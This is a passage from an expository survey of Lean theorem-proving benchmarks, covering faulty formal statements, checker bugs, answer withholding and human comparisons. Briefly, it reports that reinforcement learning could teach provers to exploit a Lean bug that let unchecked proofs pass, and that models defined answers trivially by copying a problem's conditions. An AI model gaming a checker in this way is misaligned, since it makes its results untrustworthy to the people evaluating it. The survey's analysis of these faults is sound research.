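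The larger Pythagoras-Prover solved eight problems that the larger Goedel-Prover-V2 missed, while Goedel-Prover-V2 solved one that Pythagoras-Prover missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This is some evidence that Pythagoras-Prover is better, but it rests on only nine problems.

The four provers are also closely related. Leang and colleagues trained two of them on proofs written by the larger Goedel-Prover-V2, so some of the agreement may come from that training. Four provers with less in common might disagree more often, and miniF2F might look less exhausted.

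By October 2026, *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had described miniF2F as effectively solved. Leang and colleagues had meanwhile altered its problems to try to make it useful again, and every prover they tested scored lower on the altered version.

### The move to PutnamBench

Researchers had been looking for a harder test since at least 2024. In *PutnamBench*, Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024) pointed out that standard automated solvers could immediately prove many miniF2F problems. They also wanted a continuing supply of new benchmarks because language models might already have trained on the old ones. Their replacement uses problems from the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, an annual contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, and covers topics that the IMO leaves out, such as analysis and abstract algebra.

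When a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof, miniF2F includes the answer in the formal statement, which can remove most of the difficulty. About 60% of Putnam problems ask for both. PutnamBench keeps the answer separate, so researchers can either supply it or require the prover to find it. Two doctoral students and five undergraduates spent several months formalizing PutnamBench's first 640 problems.

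The first results in Lean were very low. GPT-4 had ten attempts at each problem and solved one. The problem was to prove that for any integers a and b of at least 2, there are positive integers x, y and z with ab = xy + xz + yz + 1. GPT-4 chose x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1, which reduces the proof to simple algebra. A search method built on GPT-4 also solved one problem, and a prover trained specifically for Lean solved none.

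PutnamBench could therefore separate provers whose miniF2F scores were converging. Of the 672 problems it contained by then, Leang and colleagues list 47 solved by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 86 by Goedel-Prover-V2 and 93 by Pythagoras-Prover. The last two differ by less than two points on miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which combines a trained prover with extensive search and repeated refinement, solved 331. ByteDance has not released it, and Leang and colleagues could not establish how much computing it used per problem.

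This room for improvement disappeared within months. According to Asher and colleagues, the public leaderboard listed five systems with all 672 problems solved by the end of September 2026. Aleph Prover, Humanfia and entries from NEAR AI and Forall reported this result with answers, and Midas Prover reported it without answer placeholders.

The sudden rise partly reflects a change in the kind of system. The provers in Leang and colleagues' comparison are mostly single models trained to write Lean proofs. Many newer systems instead direct general language models through many steps, sometimes with help from a specialised prover. NEAR AI's entry, for example, uses the general model DeepSeek V4.

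PutnamBench also offers less protection against tuning than miniF2F, because its creators did not divide it into validation and test halves.

### What a nearly solved benchmark can still show

There are 203 miniF2F problems that all four of Leang and colleagues' provers solved. A prover that fails several of them probably has a fault in its training or its connection to Lean, so miniF2F is still a convenient check for such faults, even though it can no longer reliably rank the strongest systems.

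The test half of miniF2F is also still hard enough to compare provers that are small or work in a new way. The Pythagoras-Prover with 4 billion parameters solved 86.1% of it in 32 attempts, more than DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which has about 167 times as many parameters. Leang and colleagues also trained an experimental prover of the same size that writes a proof in blocks, filling in several parts of each block at once. It solved 63.3% but produced text 2.58 times as fast as the ordinary one. The experimental prover could train only on shorter texts, and the ordinary prover's score also dropped when the team gave it the same limit, so text length explains part of the gap.

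For stronger systems, cost per solution may be the more useful measure. Asher and colleagues compared seven language models on 52 lemmas from four finished parts of one Lean project, with one attempt at each lemma. The models solved between 45 and 52, too small a spread for a single run to rank them reliably. But the cost per solved lemma ranged from 4 cents for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which solved 47, to 53 cents for Claude Opus 4.8, which solved 49. Doubao Seed 2.1 Turbo solved all 52 at 8 cents each. The team therefore used inexpensive models to search for proofs and a more expensive one to coordinate them.

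## Who decides what counts as solving a problem?

Lean can check that a proof of a miniF2F problem proves the formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement matches the problem the contestants faced. They also decide whether a prover must find the answer itself, which proofs the test software should accept, and how to compare a machine's score with a student's. These decisions can change a score by more than the gap between competing provers.

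### A false theorem and a trivial one

In one miniF2F exercise, the cube root of a real number r, plus 1 divided by that cube root, equals 3. The task is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. Writing s for the cube root, s³ + 1/s³ = 3³ − 3 × 3 = 18, so r + 1/r = 18. Repeating the step gives r³ + 1/r³ = 18³ − 3 × 18 = 5778. The original Lean statement looks like a direct translation:

```lean
theorem algebra_5778 (r : ℝ)
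    (h₀ : r ^ (1/3 : ℝ) + 1 / r ^ (1/3 : ℝ) = 3) :
    r ^ 3 + 1 / r ^ 3 = 5778
```

But Mathlib's fractional powers differ from those taught at school when r is negative. The cube root of −8 is −2 at school, but 1 under Mathlib's definition, which fits a wider theory that includes complex numbers. So the hypothesis also holds when r is about −0.446. Mathlib's value for the cube root is about 0.382, and 0.382 + 1/0.382 is 3, but r³ + 1/r³ is about −11.4. The theorem is false, so no prover could solve this problem. Ospanov and colleagues confirmed this with a counterexample in Lean. One of their repairs adds the hypothesis that r is at least zero, and a Kimina prover solved the problem after they corrected it.

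A translator's mistake can also make a hard problem trivial. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe an example from CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. It comes from the 2011 IMO shortlist and concerns an infinite word in the letters a and b that repeats every N letters and no sooner. The translator expressed "no sooner" like this:

```lean
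(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N')
```

In words, no number smaller than N is a period of the word W. But zero is smaller than N, and shifting a word by zero letters leaves it unchanged, so zero is a period of every word. No word can satisfy the hypothesis, and anything follows from a hypothesis that is never true. A model found the resulting proof, which depends on three lines:

```lean
have h₁ : ¬ Function.Periodic W 0 := hW' 0 h₀
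have h₂ : Function.Periodic W 0 := fun z => rfl
exact h₁ h₂
```

The first line applies the hypothesis to zero, using the earlier fact h₀ that zero is less than N. The second proves that zero is a period, and the third derives a contradiction from these two results. Lean correctly accepted the proof, although it involves no combinatorics. Requiring N' to be greater than zero would fix the statement, and CombiBench no longer contains the faulty version.

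### The review of miniF2F

Ospanov and colleagues compared the English and formal versions of all 488 miniF2F problems by hand. They found discrepancies in more than half of them, including 16 formal statements that were impossible to prove, 13 of them in the test half. Formal versions that were too easy were much more common. They classed 40 of the 244 test problems as simplified and another 45 as excessively simplified.

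Some formal statements leave out part of the task. Problem 6 of the 1983 IMO asks contestants to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality holds, but the formal version asks only for the inequality. Others ask only for an intermediate step. One exercise asks for the x that makes the endless nested root √(x + √(x + …)) equal 9. The answer is 72, but the formal goal was only to show that 9 = √(x + 9).

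The team corrected more than 300 formal statements and released two new versions of the benchmark. In one, the English and formal statements match, but both may contain the answer. The other restores the original competition wording, so the prover has to find an answer or choose among the options, as a contestant would.

Overall, faults in the original problems made provers look better than they were. The strongest prover in the review, a small version of Goedel-Prover-V2, solved 82.0% of the original test half, 74.2% of the matched version and 72.5% of the competition version. On the 45 oversimplified problems, its total fell from 42 to 36 after correction, and an older DeepSeek prover's fell from 21 to 10. However, Goedel-Prover-V2 also solved eight of the 13 test problems that had been impossible before they were corrected.

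The review also tested a complete pipeline that starts from English, as a contestant does. A translation model had up to 128 attempts to write a Lean statement, a prover had 32 attempts to prove it, and Lean experts judged whether the theorem was faithful to the problem. These are the results on the test half for the better of two translation models:

| Prover | Version of the benchmark | Lean accepted a proof | Experts also accepted the statement |
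|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (small) | Original | 69.7% | 40.2% |
| | Matched | 63.5% | 60.2% |
| | Competition wording | 55.7% | 52.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (small) | Original | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| | Matched | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| | Competition wording | 65.6% | 61.5% |

Ospanov and colleagues summarise the improvement as a rise from 40% to 70%, but the two figures appear to come from different provers. The best pair of models improved from 49.2% to 69.7%.

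The rise came from the experts, who accepted many more of the theorems as faithful on the matched version, while Lean accepted slightly fewer of the provers' proofs. One reason is probably that the English problems now included the answers, so a theorem that gave away the answer no longer counted as a distortion. On the competition version, which is closer to what students face, the best pair reached 61.5%.

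The new versions contain mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on them and found eight provable faults in each. In one of the corrected problems that Ospanov and colleagues print, the formal statement lists the options as 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32, but the contest's options included 0, 1 and log₂ 5. The theorem is still true because the correct answer, 2, is in both lists.

### Faults in five benchmarks

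Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined miniF2F, CombiBench and three other Lean benchmarks: ProofNet, FormalMath and ProverBench. They sort faults into three classes:

- **Fidelity**: the formal statement differs from the problem, for instance because of a missing condition, the wrong kind of number or one of Lean's conventions.
- **Evaluation**: the test software accepts something that isn't a real proof.
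- **Maintenance**: the original problem was wrong, or the benchmark has changed or stopped working as Lean and Mathlib developed.

They didn't count the faults in each class. Instead, they wrote programs that look for specific hazards and ran them on 13 released versions of the five benchmarks, 10,318 statements in all. The programs produced 4,833 findings, and these were the main kinds:

| Finding | Why it is a hazard | Count |
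|---|---|---|
| Possible division by zero | In Mathlib, 2/0 = 0 | 1,518 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers | In Lean, 2 − 3 = 0 | 796 |
| Function used outside its usual domain | In Mathlib, √−1 = 0 | 540 |
| Division of integers | Lean discards the remainder | 538 |
| Added axiom | A prover can cite it as if it were a proved fact | 199 |
| Counterexample | The statement is false | 79 |

Most of these findings are warnings. The division check, for example, reports any division where it cannot show that the divisor is non-zero, although the problem may rule out zero in a way the check misses. When the team checked 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand, 42 were real faults. Only 398 of the 4,833 findings came with a machine-checked proof of the fault, and half of those were axioms in ProverBench. Several of the 13 releases are copies or subsets of others, so the same fault can count more than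 once.

The figures don't give a reliable error rate and could be too low or too high. A program can prove that a theorem is false, but it usually can't detect that a true theorem omits half of the original problem.

To see how faults affect scores, the team corrected 20 statements with proven faults. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and a Kimina prover had solved none of the originals, which were unprovable. After correction, they solved three and two respectively. On ProofNet, however, correcting weakened statements lowered the provers' scores. The effects of unprovable and weakened statements can partly cancel out, so a plausible total score is no evidence that a benchmark is sound.

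Different copies of a benchmark can also contain different tasks under the same name. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used versions of miniF2F and note that papers often don't specify which one they used. One exercise is to find the value of 2 ∗ 6, where a ∗ b is defined as aᵇ + bᵃ. A version from the company Harmonic omits the definition and requires only a proof that 2⁶ + 6² = 100.

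Strong provers sometimes expose such mistakes by finding a suspiciously easy proof. Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved Problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the formal statement was weaker than Erdős had intended. No one had noticed the error until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

### Proofs that the kernel never saw

The software that runs a test can also count a failure as a success. Ammanamanchi and colleagues traced at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed proofs, one for miniF2F and two for PutnamBench, to a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0. The proofs used `apply?`, a tactic that searches for a theorem that might finish the current step. The tactic left a gap, and a separate problem then stopped Lean before the proof reached the kernel. Lean gave neither an error nor its usual warning about gaps, so the proofs passed.

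The kernel never received the proofs, so this didn't expose a flaw in it. But reinforcement learning rewards a prover for anything the test software accepts, so a prover may learn to exploit such a bug if it occurs during training. The Lean community has since released a stricter checker, comparator, which permits only a short list of axioms and forbids certain tactics. Whoever runs the test still has to choose the version of Lean and which tactics to allow.

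### Can a model check the translation?

Reviewing thousands of statements by hand is slow, so researchers often ask a language model to do it. Ospanov and colleagues found that this can greatly overestimate how many translations are correct. One automatic method translates the Lean statement back into English and asks a model whether the result matches the original. On the original test half, this method accepted 97.5% of the translations by a model called Herald, while Lean experts accepted only 62.7%. For the Kimina translation model, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%.

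Newer models do better, even on harder material. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collected 197 cases from 18 large Lean projects, where the meaning of a theorem can depend on definitions scattered over many files. The formal version was unfaithful in 110 of them. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol judged 82.7% of the cases correctly, whereas calling every case unfaithful would have scored 56%. It missed about a fifth of the unfaithful cases. With a more structured prompt, it missed only 7% of them but raised more false alarms.

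Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the reference labels, and a person reviewed only the cases it was unsure about, so the 82.7% may partly reflect agreement between related models. For now, a model seems useful for choosing which statements a person should read first, but not for replacing that person's review.

The fidelity of formal statements also matters outside competitions. Qiu and colleagues point to a research result that OpenAI published with a Lean proof. The manuscript requires a certain object to be two-dimensional, but the formal statement omits this requirement. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation.

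### Withholding the answer

Even a true formal statement can give away the answer, as many in miniF2F do. Problem 2 of the 1962 IMO, for example, is to find every real number that satisfies an inequality with square roots. In miniF2F, the prover may assume that x satisfies the inequality and has to show that x is at least −1 and less than 1 − √31/8.

The formal version also weakens the problem. The theorem shows that no solutions lie outside the interval, but not that every number inside it is a solution. A prover could also have proved that x is at least −1 and less than 1, which would be a wrong answer in the contest.

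Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discover and Prove*, had Lean experts rewrite the miniF2F test half with the answers removed. Their version of the 1962 inequality has an extra square root, which changes the upper limit to 1 − √127/32, so the two benchmarks don't even agree on the problem. In outline, a question of this type now looks like this, where `P x` stands for the inequality and `sorry` marks a blank:

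```lean
abbrev answer : Set ℝ := sorry
theorem problem : {x : ℝ | P x} = answer := by sorry
```

The prover has to fill in the answer first and then prove that it is exactly the set of solutions. With 32 attempts per problem, the larger Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 215 of the 244 problems when the statements included the answers. When it had to supply both the answer and the proof, it solved 57.

Even the count of 57 solved problems overstates how well the prover found answers, because 47 of the 244 problems only ask for a proof. The same prover solved 33 of those 47 in another run. If it did equally well on them here, it solved only about 24 of the 197 problems with a hidden answer.

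Most of the loss disappeared when a general language model, GPT-OSS-120B, worked out the answer in English before the prover started. This system solved 201 problems. The language model found the right answer to all 197 questions, so wrong answers can't explain why the score stayed below 215. The rewritten statements may be harder to prove, as the 1962 problem suggests, or the difference may partly be chance. The language model could have memorized some of the answers, because the problems and their solutions are public.

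On PutnamBench, proving answers was also harder than finding them. The language model answered 293 of 340 questions correctly, but the combined system proved only 19 of them in Lean. Later systems have solved the whole benchmark, so the gap reflects the limits of the provers of the time.

When the answer is left blank, the people running the test must decide what counts as an answer. In the outline above, a prover could define `answer` as the set of all x that satisfy `P x`. The two sides would then be identical, and Lean would accept a one-word proof. Liu and colleagues frequently saw their models copy the problem's conditions in this way, and had to remove such solutions by hand. A human marker would immediately reject "the solutions are the numbers that solve it", but a formal rule that excludes every such answer and still allows every reasonable one is hard to write.

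### Turning marks into problems

To compare contestants' partial marks with a prover's all-or-nothing results, Trinh and colleagues divided each mark by seven, so a mark of 4 counts as 0.57 of a problem. On the 30 problems of IMO-AG-30, Sinha and colleagues report resulting averages of 15.2 for all contestants, 19.3 for bronze medallists, 22.9 for silver and 25.9 for gold. AlphaGeometry solved 25. On the 50 problems of IMO-AG-50, Chervonyi and colleagues report 40.9 for the average gold medallist, while AlphaGeometry2 solved 42.

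The conversion favours people by giving them, but not machines, credit for partial solutions. A student who earned six points on every problem would score 25.7 out of 30, almost the gold average, without completing a solution, while a machine that came equally close every time would score zero. Gold medallists also earned their medals partly through their marks on these same problems, so their average probably includes some good luck.

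The choice of problems can favour the machine. IMO-AG-30 leaves out the problems that AlphaGeometry's language couldn't express, so contestants get no credit for solving them. AlphaGeometry2's comparison is stricter because the six problems its language couldn't express count as failures. Both sets also split some contest problems into parts. AlphaGeometry2's 50 formal problems come from 45 contest problems, so a contestant's mark for one contest problem sometimes has to be used for two formal ones.

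Translation can lower the standard as well. In Problem 1 of the 2004 IMO, contestants had to show that a point P lies on the line through B and C, between the two points. AlphaGeometry's proof shows only that P lies on the line, as Trinh and colleagues acknowledge. A contest marker might have deducted marks for this, but the problem counts as solved in the benchmark.

The margins around the gold average are too small to withstand such adjustments. Sinha and colleagues claim to outperform gold medallists on the basis of 27 problems solved against an average of 25.9, a lead of 1.1 problems. AlphaGeometry2 leads by the same amount.

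Matching a gold medallist's score in geometry does not amount to winning a gold medal, which depends on all six competition problems. Trinh and colleagues asked the coach of the United States team to mark AlphaGeometry's solutions for 2000 and 2015, the years in which it solved both geometry problems. The coach recommended full marks for both problems, giving AlphaGeometry 14 of the 42 available points each year. Trinh and colleagues describe this as enough to pass the medal threshold, but gold requires many more points.

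### Time and attempts

AlphaGeometry had four graphics processors for each problem and 10,000 ordinary processors shared across all 30 problems. Contestants get four and a half hours for three problems, so Trinh and colleagues calculated how many processors AlphaGeometry would need to solve each problem within that time, or within one problem's share of it, an hour and a half. Developers can often meet a time limit by buying more hardware, so the limit means something different for a system like this than for a contestant.

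The number of attempts differs even more. AlphaGeometry's search settings allow roughly 230,000 suggestions on one problem. Zhao and colleagues point out that AlphaGeometry2 had a far larger search budget than their system. AlphaProof exceeded the contest's time limit, and Liu and colleagues note that some other formal systems also finished their solutions to the 2025 problems after the official deadline.

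Students also try ideas that fail, and markers read only what they hand in, so making many attempts isn't unfair in itself. The important difference is that a student must judge whether the final argument is right, whereas a prover can keep trying until a checker accepts something. That gives the prover an advantage in an exam, though it matters less to a mathematician who wants a correct proof and has the same checker.

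### Why compare machines with contestants at all?

Trinh and colleagues call their comparison with human contestants approximate, noting that people work from ordinary language instead of a specialised translation and that the real contest includes other subjects and forbids calculators. But a score of 25 out of 30 means little without some idea of how hard the problems are, and contestants' marks provide a measure of difficulty that the developers did not invent. The three solved problems with the lowest human marks, from 2000, 2015 and 2019, also needed AlphaGeometry's longest proofs. Trinh and colleagues found almost no relation between marks and proof length among problems on which contestants averaged more than half marks.

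Contestants' marks are therefore a reasonable guide to large differences. When marks are converted into problems solved, AlphaGeometry leads the average contestant by about ten problems, and none of the adjustments above comes close to closing that gap. However, the adjustments could easily reverse a lead of one problem over the average gold medallist.

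## Do the scores hold on problems that nobody could tune on?

Most of the scores so far come from published problems, which developers could study, train on or use to choose settings. AlphaGeometry2 scored lower on shortlisted problems, but those problems were also harder, so the lower score doesn't show how much tuning had helped. Researchers can get closer to an answer by altering familiar problems, waiting for a new contest, or testing on mathematics that contests leave out.

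### Small changes to familiar problems

Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025) started *Ineq-Comp* with 75 inequalities no harder than introductory olympiad exercises. A third follow from the AM-GM inequality, which states that the average of non-negative numbers is at least their geometric mean. Another third follow from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. People with olympiad experience stated each problem in Lean and proved it. The team then made two variants of each problem, for a total of 150 variants.

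Suppose the original problem is to prove that x² + y² ≥ 2xy for non-negative x and y. The first kind of variant repeats the inequality with new variables and usually multiplies the two copies, which gives (x² + y²)(z² + w²) ≥ 4xyzw. The second kind substitutes new expressions for the variables. For example, replacing each variable with its square root gives x + y ≥ 2√(xy). Anyone who can prove the original should find both variants easy.

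The provers did not. These are the numbers of problems solved, out of 75 in each column, with 3,200 attempts per problem:

| Prover | Originals | Repeated | Changed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 32 | 7 | 16 |
| Goedel-Prover (first version) | 37 | 15 | 22 |
| STP | 41 | 26 | 27 |
| Kimina-Prover (7 billion parameters) | 50 | 32 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7 billion parameters) | 60 | 50 | 47 |

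DeepSeek-Prover-V2 held up best, perhaps because its developers trained it to break problems into parts. Even so, its average score with only 32 attempts fell from 66% on the original problems to 47% on the repeated problems and 42% on those with changed variables.

Some of the drop on repeated problems is expected because the prover has to make the same argument twice. If it succeeds in half its attempts at the original and starts afresh on each copy, it will succeed in only a quarter of its attempts at the variant. But a person would prove the original once and use the result twice. Repetition also can't explain the worst results. Goedel-Prover solved about 12 of the 25 AM-GM originals within 32 attempts, but only one of the 25 repeated versions within 3,200.

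The proofs suggest a better explanation. The provers relied heavily on `nlinarith`, the tactic for inequalities that AlphaProof also used, and gave it facts about non-negative squares. Their proofs rarely applied AM-GM or Cauchy–Schwarz, although the comments often named the right one. This algebraic search probably becomes much harder when the number of variables doubles, even though the idea behind the proof stays the same.

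Zhao and colleagues also gave general language models a full proof of the original problem. They concluded that the models still struggled, but the results were uneven. Given 128 attempts, one DeepSeek reasoning model solved 84% of the repeated Cauchy–Schwarz problems when it had the proof and 33% when it didn't. On the repeated AM-GM problems, the proof did not help, as the model solved 16% with it and 19% without it.

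Training on the variants helped only with the problems that the team trained on. The team generated 15,000 new problems from the 25 AM-GM originals, kept about 8,000 proofs that Lean accepted, and trained Goedel-Prover on them. Its score on the repeated AM-GM problems rose from 4% to 56% with 3,200 attempts, but its scores on variants of the other 50 originals, and on AM-GM problems with changed variables, hardly changed. The prover had evidently learned to handle repetition only in those 25 problems. Its miniF2F score stayed the same, so miniF2F would not have revealed the original weakness or how narrow the improvement was.

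The two benchmarks can also rank provers differently. The first Goedel-Prover scored slightly higher than STP on miniF2F but lower on the inequalities. A team choosing between them by miniF2F score would have picked the one that did worse with these changes.

Leang and colleagues later applied a similar idea to miniF2F itself. A language model wrote five altered versions of each of the 244 test problems, for example by generalising the statement, asking for an intermediate step or changing the numbers. The team kept the two that another model rated as most different, which made a new set of 488. With 32 attempts per problem, the scores fell only slightly:

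| Prover | Original test half | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover (32 billion) | 89.8% | 85.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (32 billion) | 88.1% | 83.6% |
| Pythagoras-Prover (4 billion) | 86.1% | 83.2% |

Provers that had only memorized proofs of the original statements would have lost far more. Both Pythagoras provers had trained on other problems altered in the same way, and the team links the smaller one's modest drop to this training. But the larger one's score fell 4.8 points despite the same training, slightly more than Goedel-Prover-V2's.

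The provers also failed on some of the simpler altered problems. All four provers in the team's comparison failed 14% of the altered problems, compared with 9% of the originals. A fifth of the altered problems that at least one prover missed came from MATH, the source of many of miniF2F's routine exercises. That share was smaller on the original test.

Some of the 68 altered problems that no prover solved may be impossible, because the team checked that each altered statement was well formed but not that it was true. Generalising a true statement can easily make it false. For example, n² ≥ n holds for every whole number but not for every real number.

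The two larger provers disagreed at almost the same rate on the altered set (3.5%) as on the original (3.7%). Leang and colleagues also present the altered set as better at separating strong provers, because these two disagreed on 17 problems instead of nine, but the altered set has twice as many problems.

### New contests

A new olympiad paper protects better against memorization than an altered problem does, because nobody can train on it beforehand. In 2025, two general models that write proofs in ordinary language, Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model, each solved five of the six IMO problems and scored 35 of 42 points. Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which write proofs in Lean, also solved five, though Seed-Prover needed extra time after the contest. All four missed Problem 6, a combinatorics problem about covering a grid with tiles.

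In 2026, Axiom Math reported that its Lean prover, AxiomProver, had scored 42 of 42 at the IMO, with Lean checking every solution. The company had earlier announced that AxiomProver solved all the problems in the 2025 Putnam. Combinatorics had looked like a weak point for formal provers since AlphaProof failed both combinatorics problems in 2024, but AxiomProver's reported IMO score means it solved the problems in every subject.

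The gap between the two kinds of system had therefore closed by 2026, at least on olympiad problems. Their scores still provide different evidence, because people have to check the formal statement for one kind and the whole proof for the other.

Testing a prover on a new contest can't rule out that it was designed for that contest's style of problem. Developers know years in advance which subjects will come up, roughly how hard the problems will be, and that short solutions without advanced mathematics will exist. They can choose training problems to match. If a team never teaches its prover to work with integrals because the IMO doesn't use them, next year's IMO won't reveal the gap, even though every problem on it is new.

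Six problems is also a very small sample. A prover that solves 61% of such problems would solve all six about one time in 20. The chance that some prover gets a perfect score by luck is higher if several teams enter and only the best results attract attention. AxiomProver's success on the Putnam makes luck a less plausible explanation, but the Putnam is also a contest with short, self-contained problems.

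### Unfinished proofs and graduate mathematics

Outside contests, a theorem often depends on definitions that someone wrote for one project. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) collects such theorems from 78 active Lean projects and turns each missing proof, marked `sorry`, into a task. The team tested provers on 1,000 of the most recent tasks, 562 of them from projects that formalize a particular theorem or theory.

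| Method | Share of gaps filled |
|---|---|
| Standard Lean tactics, without a model | 8.4% |
| Kimina-Prover (8 billion), 32 attempts | 7.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (32 billion), 32 attempts | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 32 attempts | 15.4% |
| Gemini Flash 3, 32 attempts | 20.5% |
| Gemini Flash 3 with error messages, up to 16 rounds | 27.9% |
| The same, with library search | 30.3% |
| All methods combined | 35.7% |

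Despite its high miniF2F score, Goedel-Prover-V2 did little better here than a list of standard tactics. One task was to prove that squaring the size of a certain kind of random path preserves continuity from the right and the existence of limits from the left. Goedel-Prover-V2 outlined a proof but left every step blank. Gemini Flash 3 succeeded by looking at the project's own definition and proving the two properties separately.

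Letson and colleagues suggest that the specialised provers did badly because they had trained mainly on competition mathematics. Their training on an older version of Lean, and on proving whole theorems instead of filling gaps in existing ones, could also have contributed. But both provers did relatively better on gaps from benchmark projects, which fits the competition-training explanation.

The low totals are harder to interpret because nobody knows how many of the 1,000 gaps can be filled. A project's author may have left a gap because the claim was false. The test also did not let provers add their own lemmas to the file. Comparisons between provers on the same gaps are therefore more informative than the percentages.

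*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested only general models, on 200 graduate-level problems from textbooks and qualifying exams. Experienced Lean users wrote and reviewed the formal statements. The team keeps most of the problems private, which protects the Lean versions from contamination, though many of the underlying theorems have published proofs. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 33.5%, and the next best solved 18.5%. The team chose problems that would challenge a capable model of late 2025, so the low scores are partly a result of the selection.

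*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, November 2026) uses 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources, chosen to cover material that was not already in Mathlib. Experts wrote the formal statements. The model receives the textbook's proof, but has to build any missing definitions and lemmas before it can write the proof in Lean. It can spend up to $200 on each task.

GPT-6 Astra completed 281 of the 341 tasks (82%). These supporting definitions and lemmas made up 94% of the lines of Lean that its proofs used. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, completed 150 tasks, and Claude Opus 5, from July, completed 211. These models had the same tasks and spending limit, so the rise is much better evidence of progress than a comparison between benchmarks would be.

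GPT-5.6 Sol completed 163 of the 230 tasks with a single gap when it could run Lean and revise its proofs, but only six when it had to answer at once. Having the textbook proof mattered far less. Claude Opus 5 completed 204 tasks with it and 200 without it. Arnal and colleagues attribute this small difference to the models' existing mathematical knowledge, which may well include the proofs. The benchmark therefore shows that models can now formalize unfamiliar areas of mathematics, but not that they discovered the arguments.

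### Open problems

An open problem has no complete known solution to memorize. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) reported the first large test of formal proof search on such problems. In Google DeepMind's system, AlphaProof Nexus, general Gemini models write proofs with gaps and can call AlphaProof to fill them. Other models rank the unfinished proofs, and the search builds on the better ones.

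The team ran it on 353 formal statements of questions that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. It resolved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. One of them, Problem 125, concerns two sets of whole numbers. Set A contains those whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and set B those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether, up to any large limit, at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers can be written as a number from A plus a number from B.

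The system proved that the share of numbers covered by sums of a member of A and a member of B can become as small as one likes. Its proof repeatedly uses the gaps that appear whenever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4, as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 are. In this case, the largest member of A below 243 is 121 and the largest member of B below 256 is 85, so two such numbers add up to at most 206. Any larger member of either set is at least 243, so no sum lies between 207 and 242.

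Erdős's original question didn't specify which kind of density he meant. The system proved a result for one reading, and after people amended the statement to another, it proved that too. The total also depends on interpretation. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements belong to seven numbered problems, and they count four of those problems as unambiguously resolved. The others include parts and variants of problems that otherwise remain open.

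AlphaProof's contribution is also uncertain. A simpler version of the system, without AlphaProof or the ranking of unfinished proofs, later solved all nine as well, although it cost more on the hardest. A general model checking its work with Lean was therefore enough for these nine. Tsoukalas and colleagues tested the simpler version only on problems that the full system had already solved, so the comparison can't show how many others the full system made possible.

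The second part of the study used conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database of sequences such as the primes. AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of the 492 conjectures. It had to start each proof by checking the first few terms of the sequence, to catch mistakes in the formal definition.

General models soon did much better. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, gave them the same 492 conjectures, ordinary programming tools and up to $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, or 30%, while AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 9%. Opus's average cost was about $10 per solution, similar to the DeepMind team's estimate for AlphaProof Nexus. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random sample of 100 of the conjectures, with up to $200 for each. These figures include disproofs and probably some conjectures with faulty formal statements.

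People also compiled these lists of open problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs the website that catalogues Erdős's questions. The 353 statements were those contributors had already added to Formal Conjectures, a public collection of problems in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. For the OEIS set, mathematicians proposed the conjectures and volunteer editors approved them. A Gemini model then selected 500 of 2,649, following instructions to choose problems that were interesting, not famous, and suited to automated proving. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the final set.

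The choice of problems affects the success rate. Many OEIS conjectures have probably received little attention, and nearly half concern sequences whose entries list no outside links or references. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom looked for hard problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom calls the choice personal and subjective, and seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, a favourite topic of Bloom's. With up to $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems and four other models resolved none.

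With further attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved five in total. One, open since 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. Powers of 2 have this property, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture that the largest member of a set of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

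The extra attempts brought the total computing cost to over $220,000. Reports of solved problems usually leave out such costs, along with the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not." Even when a report gives the number of problems attempted, the figures can mislead. One project reported 13 results from 700 Erdős problems labelled open. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate, because some of the 13 were solutions found in existing papers and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

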